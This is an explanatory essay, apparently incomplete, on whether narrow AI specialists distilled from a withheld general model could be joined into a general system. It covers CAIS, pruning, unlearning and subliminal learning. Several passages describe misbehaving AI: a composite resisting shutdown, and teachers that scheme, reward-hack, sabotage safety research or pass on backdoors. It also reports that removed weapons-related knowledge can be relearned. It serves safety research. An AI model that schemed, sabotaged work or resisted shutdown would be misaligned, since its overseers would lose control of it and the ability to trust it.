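# Can many narrow AI specialists, once combined, regain the generality that distillation removed?

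## Why distil narrow specialists, and what happens when they are joined

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an already trained model, the teacher, on a chosen set of inputs. The student usually has fewer parameters and costs less to run. Developers distil to make smaller versions of their flagship models or to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies. The teacher is normally a general model, meaning a single model competent at very many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for much the same thing.

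Distillation is also the basis of a safety proposal. A developer could train a powerful general model, keep it in house, and release only a range of specialists distilled from it, each built to do one bounded kind of task. Customers would get one model that writes Python and another that reads chest scans, but nobody outside the company would get the general model. The objection is that customers could combine the specialists using software that sends each part of a job to the right one, and the combined system might be able to do whatever the withheld model could. Researchers have worried about this since at least 2015.

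### How distillation makes a model narrow

For a given input, a language model or an image classifier produces a probability for every possible output, and distillation makes use of the whole list. Write p_T(y|x) for the probability that the teacher gives to output y on input x, and p_S(y|x) for the student's. Training adjusts the student to make the following quantity small, where D is the chosen set of inputs:

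$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, and large when the student assigns almost no probability to an output that is likely under the teacher. The loss L is the average divergence over D.

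Suppose the teacher reads handwritten digits and is given a smudged 8. It assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "8", 0.2 to "6" and 0.1 to "0", while the student assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085, and the next training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. From the correct answer alone, the student would learn only that the image shows an 8, but from the teacher's probabilities it can also learn that this 8 looks somewhat like a 6.

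The student's narrowness comes from D, the set of inputs over which the loss is averaged. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used only images of even digits to distil a network that recognises all ten digits, and only Python files to distil Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model from Meta. In both cases they first flattened the probabilities with a setting called temperature, so that the teacher's less likely outputs counted for more. The loss doesn't cover odd digits in the first case or French poetry in the second. It therefore trains the student to match the teacher on D, but neither preserves nor removes skills outside D.

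A developer who wants a narrow model could train it on narrow data from the start instead of distilling it from a general teacher. One reason to use a teacher is that the strongest systems in most fields are currently general ones, as Michaud and colleagues observe. They also found a toy case in which broad training was nearly necessary. Their networks had to work out whether the number of ones among sixteen particular bits was odd or even, a task that breaks into four easier versions on four bits each. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within two billion examples, but 27 of 40 did when the four easier tasks were mixed in. They call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad range of text. Still, the result gives some reason to think that for certain skills, someone has to train a broad model first, even if only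 the narrow one is deployed.

### Why narrowness might be safer

The simplest safety argument for narrow specialists is that they can be trained without hazardous skills. A coding assistant does not need what a general model knows about pathogens or nerve agents, and a specialist cannot pass on knowledge it never acquired.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may also be easier to understand internally, and that it may be easier to verify that they have the properties their makers want. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) reach a similar view from software engineering in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. If a system offers only a few services, each can have a written specification that an auditor can hold it to. They add that a model trained on everybody's pooled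 data is easier for a malicious contributor to corrupt. They find it absurd that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, as if a general practitioner had more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye.

The remaining argument is about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators and they can no longer stop it. To get by without human help, a system would need many different skills, including obtaining money and computing power, dealing with people, and recovering when its plans failed. A superb chess engine has none of these skills. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the point to narrow agents, which take actions within one field, whether developers train them on limited data or distil them from a generalist. People might run such agents safely if limited capabilities keep the risk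 of losing control small enough, and could restrict them further, for example by allowing a driving system only to drive. The same passage includes a warning that narrow AIs could collude.

A diagram popular in AI safety shows three overlapping circles for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (here, competence at the task in hand). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies where all three overlap, and systems in that region are the hardest to control. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a long essay against building AGI, uses the diagram to distinguish "Tool AI", which stays outside the triple overlap. An auction-bidding bot has mainly autonomy, a small language model has breadth without much competence, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, excels at only one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and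 need more care. A future car that drove better than any human would have autonomy and intelligence, but it would pose a negligible risk of escaping control because it could only drive.

Each circle has a corresponding precaution. Engineers can reduce a system's autonomy by confining it to a sandbox, which limits what it can touch. They can use a model no cleverer than the job requires. Or they can reduce its breadth by distilling it into a narrow specialist. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from November 2025, similarly favours systems that "tend towards the domain specific" over an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. It describes a direction but does not commit the company to withholding general models.

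### What a joined system looks like

Nearly all the arguments for narrowness are about models that work alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a small example of agents working together. Someone wants a financial analysis of a company, and no available agent can produce one alone. Agent A takes the request, divides it up, and sends Agent B to search for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts revenue and net income figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from those figures and the market news. Agent A then summarises the results.

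Agent A is the planner, the component that breaks a goal into subtasks, assigns them and joins the results. Other writers call it an orchestrator, a coordinator or an overseer. A router only picks the specialist best suited to a request and hands over the whole request. If the customer had asked only for last year's net income from a stored filing, a router could have passed the question to Agent C, with no further step needed.

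Scaffolding is the ordinary software around the models that gives them memory and tools, runs them in loops and lets them call one another. In the example, scaffolding would pass the filings from B to C and give D somewhere to run its code. Together, the specialists, planner and scaffolding form a composite.

The composite can write a financial analysis that none of its four members could write alone. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a small-scale example of how human-level general ability might first arrive, as a "patchwork AGI" spread over a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Under the definition from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a system's generality depends on how many tasks outsiders can request, and therefore on where one draws the system's boundary. Agent C by itself is a specialist, but a composite with several hundred members and a good planner may be very general. By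 the same definition, a system with enormous internal complexity is still specialised if it offers the public only one or two well-specified services.

The idea that breadth can come from narrow parts is an ordinary one, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues trace to the foundations of computing. On the Church–Turing thesis, any computation is made up of many elementary operations, each as specialised as an operation can be.

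K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a safety strategy on such compositions. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) uses "distillation" in a different sense from the one above. He imagined an advanced AI compressing another into the smallest program that could still learn anything, with almost no knowledge of the world left inside it. Developers would then teach separate copies separate subjects and record what each copy had seen. They could also reset a copy to its starting state after every job so that it accumulated nothing. Because a narrow specialist can handle only part of most problems, he proposed linking several. In his example of an engineering system, one component talks to the user, others generate candidate designs, and others test the designs in simulation.

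Four years later, Drexler (2019) made the composite central to *Reframing Superintelligence*, which models advanced AI as comprehensive AI services (CAIS). CAIS is a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task, that together come to cover the tasks people want done. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can extend itself wherever it falls short. General intelligence belongs to the collection as a whole. The collection can supply autonomous agents, but progress does not depend on them. CAIS does not require anyone to start with a general model and distil it, but it matters here because Drexler expects and wants the return of generality that the objection treats as a failure. *Keep the Future Human* takes the same view of Tool AI. No component would come close to AGI, but the composite would be highly general and highly capable, and people would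 keep it under strict control.

### The objection as an argument

Drexler wrote in 2015 that his techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine specialists into systems with "emergent and effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities". For specialists distilled from a withheld general model, this worry can be stated as an argument with five premises.

1. Specialists keep strong skills. On its own kind of task, a distilled specialist performs about as well as the general model it came from.
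2. The specialists' skills together cover most of the tasks that the general model could do, or somebody can fill the gaps.
3. Broad tasks can be split among specialists, which work on the parts separately, and the results can be joined into a whole of comparable quality.
4. A planner can do the splitting, assigning and joining without being the withheld general model or its equal.
5. What made the general model dangerous belongs to what a whole system can do or pursue, and does not depend on one network holding all the abilities.

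Therefore the composite is as dangerous as the general model, and withholding the general model has bought no safety.

Premise 2's clause about gaps allows several remedies. A developer might train another specialist, as in CAIS, where making new services is itself a service. A composite might also hire people for the parts of a task it cannot do, a possibility Tomašev and colleagues raise for tasks that need expertise or physical work.

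If the specialists are strong, cover the full range of tasks and can divide the work among themselves, then together they regain broad ability. Neither Drexler nor the advocates of Tool AI need deny this. Where that breadth sits in the system depends on whether the planner must itself be general. Drexler described the decomposition of tasks into narrower ones as "itself a specialty", which would make the planner another narrow component. But if only a model as general as the withheld one can divide up an unfamiliar job, then a customer with a full set of specialists still lacks the part that would make them a general system, and whoever supplies that part has released a general model.

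Premise 5 links ability to danger, and its phrase "do or pursue" covers two cases. In the first, a composite might help a user design a pathogen, with each specialist answering a question that looks harmless on its own, while the system has no aim beyond finishing the task. In the second, the composite would be pursuing an aim, for example by working over months to keep its operators from switching it off. Narrowness was supposed to protect against the first by removing hazardous knowledge and against the second by removing the breadth needed for independent action.

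## What a distilled specialist keeps and what it lacks

Drexler uses machine translation to show that a system's task can be narrow while its knowledge has no clear limit. To translate well, a system needs to know about sport, law, chemistry, jokes and human motives, because writers assume their readers have such knowledge. Google's 2016 translation system learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and Drexler expected developers to keep adding knowledge of the world because it improves the translations.

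Drexler thinks such a translator can be safe because its training holds it to a single function. He warns that similar knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous company that pursues profit without constraint. On this view, safety depends on the task staying fixed. But the argument that a specialist cannot pass on hazardous knowledge requires that the specialist lack that knowledge, and a system that translates virology papers well probably contains some knowledge of virology. Anyone who can retrain the translator, or prompt it to do another task, may be able to use that knowledge.

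Premise 1 of the objection is that a specialist does its own job about as well as the general model would. The safety proposal also needs the specialist to be bad at nearly everything else. Whether a specialist meets either condition depends on how the developer made it.

### Four grades of narrowness

A developer can narrow a general model more or less deeply.

- An instructed specialist is the general model itself, with an instruction ahead of every request, such as an order to answer only tax questions.
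- A fine-tuned specialist is the general model after further training on examples of one job. The training changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but nobody tries to take anything out.
- A stripped specialist is a general model from which the developer has tried to remove particular skills or knowledge, either by more training or by cutting out parts of the network.
- A from-scratch specialist starts as a network with random weights. It learns only from data for its job, or from a teacher's outputs on such data, and never learns the rest.

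Telling a model to avoid a subject removes almost none of its knowledge of that subject. *DUET* (2026) tested a model on 500 questions about Harry Potter. The model scored 39.99 without restrictions and 4.52 with a prefix that steered it away from the subject. A prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions then brought the score back to 37.62. The same attack raised the score of a student distilled from the restricted model only from 5.98 to 7.27, because the student's restriction was in its weights rather than in a prompt.

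Fine-tuning can specialise a model without making it narrow. In *SAGE-32B*, Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model, to plan and use software tools, partly on millions of worked examples from a stronger teacher model. They describe the result as a specialised tool, but it scored 89.67% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, up from 82.67% for the original model. It also improved on a multilingual version of the test. In its standard mode, its score in competition mathematics fell from 82.33% to 78.87%, which they attribute to training on strict tool syntax using up some of the model's capacity.

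### Whether compactness strips out the rest

Drexler argues that specialists should end up narrow even if nobody looks for unwanted skills to remove. Off-task abilities take memory and compute, so a developer who optimises hard for cost will end up without them. Just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system will not plan a vehicle's route.

He takes the argument furthest for learning kernels, the compact learning programs of his 2015 proposal. Developers would score kernels on a weighted sum of their length in bits and the resources they use, and accept only those that still perform well on a set of test tasks. A kernel that stores geography it does not need scores worse than an otherwise identical kernel without it, because it is longer. The kernel can omit such knowledge because later training supplies whatever a task requires. For example, a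 program can play Go superbly without representing the fact that it is playing a game.

The argument is limited because compactness removes only what the task does not use, and translation uses a great deal. A learning kernel also keeps the ability to learn, so it stays ignorant only while somebody controls what it sees. Finally, the argument is about what an ideal optimiser would produce, and real training may stop well short of that.

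In a small test by Michaud and colleagues, parity networks learned the sixteen-bit composite task only when they were also trained on the four simpler tasks that make it up. The researchers propose that the first layer solves the simpler tasks and the next layer combines the answers. Consistent with this, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task, compared with 19 of 40 with one, and the deeper networks learned much faster. If they are right, a specialist in the composite skill must also keep the simpler skills, because it uses them as steps in its calculation.

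They then trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks and tried to keep one family's composite skill while deleting the other's. Their method was pruning, which removes parts of a finished network. For each hidden neuron g they calculated a score from the loss L, a measure of the network's errors on the wanted task:

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^{*}),y)\big]\,\right|$$

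Here θ stands for the network's weights and θ*_g for the same weights with neuron g removed. A low score means the wanted task hardly depends on that neuron, so they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first and then briefly retrained the network to repair the damage. Even after pruning as much as the wanted skill allowed, they could often recover some of the unwanted skill because the two skills shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied between training runs, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently.

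Adding pressure for compactness changed the result. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the wanted task with a penalty on the total size of each neuron's weights:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

This penalty drives whole neurons to zero. After 10,000 steps with it, they could prune more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. Drexler's argument predicts this result, but the test used a toy network with two unrelated skills, and chemistry and nerve agents are more closely related.

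On more realistic tasks, they found that pruning needed less training data than distillation to produce a network of a given size and performance. For handwritten even digits, they required every small network to reach 97% accuracy, against 98.7% on all digits for the large network they started from. Pruning also worked below 25 hidden neurons, where neither distillation nor ordinary training could reliably reach 97%. For Python, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, removing between 50% and 95% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers along with many of its internal channels, and then retrained it on code. They also distilled the larger Llama-3.1-8B into fresh networks of various sizes. The pruned models needed far less training data to reach the same loss on Python at the same size. They call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune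 the settings of the language-model experiments.

Oddly, it hardly mattered which parts of the model Michaud and colleagues cut. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the carefully pruned model matched the original's loss of about 1.3, and a randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. Llama's Python ability does not seem to be confined to a separate set of neurons that a developer could extract. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so their language-model experiments do not show whether the models lost other skills.

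They also raise a doubt about premise 1. A general model might be a huge collection of separate circuits, in which case a developer could in principle transfer the Python ones and get a specialist just as good at Python. But if the model's ability comes from one unified algorithm, an equally strong specialist may need that algorithm too, and then it would be hard to make the specialist both strong and narrow.

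### Removing a skill so that it stays removed

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a skill from a finished model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested it by trying to bring the skill back, which is called relearning. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half English and half Korean, and then tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model on the English half alone. A parallel experiment tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

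In their first experiment, they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same oracle. They then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, while the randomly initialized copy learned about as slowly as the oracle. Before this fine-tuning, the two copies gave nearly the same answers, so an auditor who only asked them questions could not have told which one still had Korean hidden in its weights.

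A developer would not normally have an oracle, because making one means filtering all the training data. Lee and colleagues therefore tried three existing unlearning methods on the original model and distilled each result into a fresh network of the same size. One method raises the model's error on unwanted material, another makes its predictions there as uncertain as possible, and the third scrambles its internal activations. In every case the fresh student relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than the model it copied. In some cases it relearned at close to the same pace as a model trained on filtered data.

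The teacher's quality mattered. The scrambling method did worst in arithmetic, where it had left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. The uncertainty method had left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also looked for a middle way. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

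$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The suppressed weights are those of the unlearned model, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. In most runs, the repair stopped once the student had recovered 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted skill. Greater damage slowed relearning and increased the compute needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much compute and needing labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

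The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a real model, Gemma-2-2B. They tested it on WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for measuring knowledge useful in making weapons. UNDO slowed the relearning of this knowledge, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on data amounting to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

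These students differ somewhat from the specialists in the safety proposal. Lee and colleagues removed one skill from a broad model, and their distillation data included the unwanted material, labelled with the unlearned teacher's poor predictions, whereas a Python specialist would be trained only on Python. The effect of the starting weights still applies to such specialists. Pruning saves compute by reusing the general model's weights, but reusing old weights is also why the Korean came back so quickly. A developer who mainly wanted to save compute would therefore prune, while one worried about relearning would train a new network from scratch.

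Work in 2026 has not made stripping dependable. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that how far an unlearned model's weights have moved from the original is a poor guide to whether it will resist relearning, because random damage also moves the weights a long way and ruins wanted skills. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, had more success by deleting parts of the network. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks and send each token through a few of them. They added new subnetworks, trained the model to concentrate hazardous knowledge there, and cut them out before release. A light round of ordinary unlearning removed some of the hazardous knowledge that remained.

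Jin and colleagues then applied standard fine-tuning to the models, using 250 million tokens. On WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the model produced by the best competing method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. Their own model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The competing model's recovery is worrying because customers routinely do standard fine-tuning. Earlier work that Jin and colleagues cite found that even training on unrelated data can restore removed knowledge, so a customer could undo the developer's work by accident.

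### Traits that travel with the data

So far the unwanted material has been a skill that somebody could name and test for. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells the teacher that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything else. The student trains on the remaining replies without seeing the instruction about cats. Afterwards, when asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

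Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, and failed to find it between models with independent starting weights. A rough calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

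$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and this is no longer guaranteed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the two networks need a shared start, because both must link the same hidden bias to the same small shifts in the numbers.

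Later experiments give conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instruction matched the one from its training, but in only 12.9% with no opening instruction. The rate before training was 8.9%.

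Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but with number lists it was far weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the trained students preferred the target animal more strongly than any untreated control did, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

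A second experiment by Tang and colleagues is closer to distillation as developers practise it. The student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of from sampled text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in their comparison of small models a shared base gave no consistent advantage. Part of the explanation is that the teacher assigned a probability to the word "bear" at every position, even though the training text never mentioned bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely words, transfer fell sharply. A Python specialist could acquire traits in the same way, because restricting the inputs to Python does not restrict the vocabulary over which the teacher gives probabilities.

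These were mostly tiny models, and liking bears is harmless. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites experiments in which students acquired something more serious in the same way: backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Students also acquired a contrived ability to predict the outputs of a randomly initialised network. No student in this work recovered a broad skill, such as Korean, from unrelated data. So the experiments give some reason to fear that a Python specialist will pick up its teacher's inclinations, but little reason to fear that it will pick up virology.

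### Dispositions that distillation might drop

Inclinations matter most if the teacher is untrustworthy. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a powerful model that may be scheming, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. It proposes training a weaker, trusted model on examples of the powerful model's work, in the hope that the weaker model learns the ability without the scheming.

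The student might not inherit the original model's scheming, because the developer can choose the examples it learns from. The original training may have needed tasks on which the model learned to reward-hack, that is, to get high marks by exploiting flaws in the marking. Once the model is capable, the developer can have it produce fresh examples on other tasks and discard those that contain cheating. If cheating taught the original model to scheme, the student may never learn to. More speculatively, the student might imitate a range of possible schemers instead of being a single consistent one, and some of these would make mistakes that people could catch.

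Redwood Research also describes three ways this could fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to filter out, such as safety research that the teacher has quietly sabotaged. Even examples that contain nothing bad may carry enough information about the teacher for training to rebuild a similar structure inside the student, and subliminal learning looks like a small case of this. Finally, training any sufficiently clever model to perform well may tend to produce a schemer, in which case the student would become one regardless of the teacher. Redwood rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising.

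A developer could also use the same control over examples to limit what the student knows, for instance to produce a capable model that knows very little about AI. But the student could infer some of the missing facts from the way the teacher works, and a scheming teacher might deliberately hide knowledge in its examples. A narrow specialist should be an easier case than the broadly capable student Redwood has in mind, if only because a developer can check chest-scan reports more thoroughly than examples of every kind of work.

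### What to assume about each grade

| Grade | Strength at its own job | Ability outside its job | What brings the rest back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | That of the general model | All of it | A well-chosen prompt |
| Fine-tuned | Often better than before | Most of it, with some losses | Often just a request |
| Stripped | Somewhat reduced in places | Everything the developer did not target, and often traces of what they did | Often a little fine-tuning, even on unrelated data |
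| From scratch | Close to the teacher's on some tasks, uncertain on others | Skills the job rests on, and perhaps some of the teacher's traits | Learning it anew |

Premise 1 is true by definition for an instructed specialist and is usually a safe assumption for a fine-tuned one. But neither kind offers the protection that narrowness was supposed to bring, because each specialist already has most of the general model's breadth, and a customer doesn't need to combine a dozen of them to regain it.

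Combining specialists makes a real difference only when the individual specialists lack something, as those trained from scratch and those stripped more thoroughly do. For these, premise 1 is plausible but not established. Redwood thinks distillation can already reproduce most or all of a model's performance with relatively little compute, assuming a student about as large as its teacher and potentially a huge number of examples. It is confident that little compute is enough for abilities that come from reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. It is less sure about the broad knowledge from a model's initial training, and does not know whether distillation could match GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original compute.

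The premise should hold best for tasks like chess, which need little knowledge of the world. In translation, law or medicine, a specialist as good as the general model will probably have to know much of what the general model knows.

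## Whether many narrow skills amount to general ability

Suppose every specialist in a catalogue is as good at its own job as the general model it came from. Premise 2 of the objection is that the specialists together cover most of what the general model could do, or that somebody can fill the gaps. The task-space model in Drexler's 2019 report is the most detailed account of how this might work.

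### Services as tiles

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. The space has many dimensions because tasks differ in many ways, such as subject, kind of output and time allowed. Each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor, and a broader service is a bigger tile. A gap between tiles is a set of tasks for which nobody has yet built a service.

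The picture also suggests a way to build the system. Neural networks commonly represent things as vectors, which are lists of numbers, arranged so that similar things have similar vectors. Drexler proposes giving tasks and services vectors in one shared space. When a request arrives, the system computes a vector q for it and picks the service s whose vector k_s points in the most similar direction:

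$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\; \frac{q\cdot k_s}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k_s\rVert}$$

The fraction is called cosine similarity. It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and is close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for how much a task involves translation and the second for how much it involves law. A request to translate a French contract might have the vector (0.6, 0.8). A translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and a contract-drafting service at (0, 1) scores 0.8, so the request goes to the drafting service, which may not be able to handle French. To avoid such mistakes, developers would have to train the task and service vectors together until the closeness between them predicts how well a service performs a task. Drexler imagines vectors that also record practical constraints, such as whether the task is safety-critical.

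The search should take little computation. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. Alibaba uses it to recommend products from a stock of billions. Drexler also points out that neural networks perform similar lookups internally, for example when a mixture-of-experts model selects the subnetworks that will process a fragment of text. These cases are good evidence that matching can be fast at a large scale, but weaker evidence that the match will be good enough, because a nearest service always exists, even when nothing in the catalogue can do the task.

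Drexler deals with the gaps by adding slower layers. If an existing service nearly fits, the system can fine-tune it. If none does, a metalearning service can train a new model for the task on demand. One metalearning service can cover many tasks by producing many different services, but the first use of each takes time, data and computing power. If the metalearning services fail, automated AI research can look for new network designs, training methods and data sets.

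Drexler concludes that an integrated and extensible collection like this "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He defines general intelligence as a capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and skills, including engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning. A collection that can keep developing services in all these areas meets that definition. The argument depends mostly on the slower layers, because without them the system has only the services that somebody has already made.

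### How much a fixed catalogue covers

A calculation gives some feel for the problem. It is an illustration with invented assumptions, and nobody has measured the real figures. Suppose the general model can do a million types of task and each specialist covers exactly one type. Suppose also that a type's frequency falls as 1/rank, so that the second commonest type comes up half as often as the commonest, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. The commonest n types then account for this share of all requests:

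$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} 1/r} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.577}{14.39}$$

| Specialists in the catalogue | Requests needing one skill | Jobs needing three independent skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 59% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of specialists raises the share of requests covered by about 16 percentage points, so the first thousand specialists cover more requests than the next 99,000. Covering the last 16% of requests would take another 900,000 specialists.

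The right-hand column is for jobs that need three skills and fail if any one is missing. If the three skills are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that the catalogue has all of them is C(n)³. A catalogue of 10,000 specialists that can handle 68% of single requests can therefore finish only 31% of these jobs. Finishing 90% of them would require about 610,000 specialists.

These results depend heavily on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If it fell as 1/rank², the 1,000 most common types would cover more than 99.9% of requests, but if all types were equally common, they would cover only 0.1%. The number of types is also arbitrary, since one person might count translation as a single task and another might count every pair of languages and every subject separately. A real specialist may also cover many similar types, in which case the catalogue would cover more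 requests than the table shows.

Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. A job that needs contract law is more likely than most to need company law, and a developer who sells one of those specialists will probably sell the other. In the extreme case where a catalogue always has all of a job's skills or none of them, the figure would stay at 68%.

The calculation also weights every request equally. If hazardous requests are rare, a catalogue could cover 99.9% of requests and still lack every hazardous skill, which is the goal of the safety proposal. Finally, the calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks, although people keep finding new things they want done.

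### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the real test is tasks nobody listed in advance. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Measuring it requires accounting for how much the system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how much the new tasks differed from anything it had met.

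Chollet objects to ordinary tests of skill because a developer can get a high score by using enough data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough stored situations, it could master any game for which its developer can generate unlimited data, but it would be no better prepared for the next game. Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

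Chollet's imaginary program works much like Drexler's matching step. A composite with a fixed catalogue looks up the nearest specialist, and adding specialists only gives it more entries to look up. Each specialist can still handle new examples of its own task, such as chest scans it has never seen, which Chollet calls local generalisation. But by his definition, a composite with a million fixed specialists need not be any more intelligent than one with ten. He thought the deep learning models of 2019 were themselves close to lookup tables. That description is out of date for general models, but it still fits a catalogue that nobody can extend.

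Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when someone only wants a particular task done. This matters for safety because a person who wants help with one known hazardous procedure needs only specialists with the relevant skills, whether or not the composite can learn unrelated tasks.

Both ways of defining generality, by performance and by skill acquisition, have problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that performance-based definitions can be loose enough for existing systems to pass trivially, while those based on skill acquisition can be so strict that the test measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

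Drexler is closer to Chollet than his tiles might suggest, because he also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The expert could still solve those problems after taking a drug that blocked new long-term memories. In AI the separation is routine, because a model can stay unchanged after it is trained and released. Drexler sees this as good for safety, because a system that does not change while it works is easier to predict.

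Drexler holds that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He puts that ability in a separate service, so a combined system can gain a skill without any of its parts modifying itself. In a 2018 talk, he explained that the C in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", "does the work of the G in AGI". This is true only because the services include developing new services. A fixed set of specialists, however large, is therefore not general by Drexler's standard or by Chollet's.

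### Who makes the missing specialist

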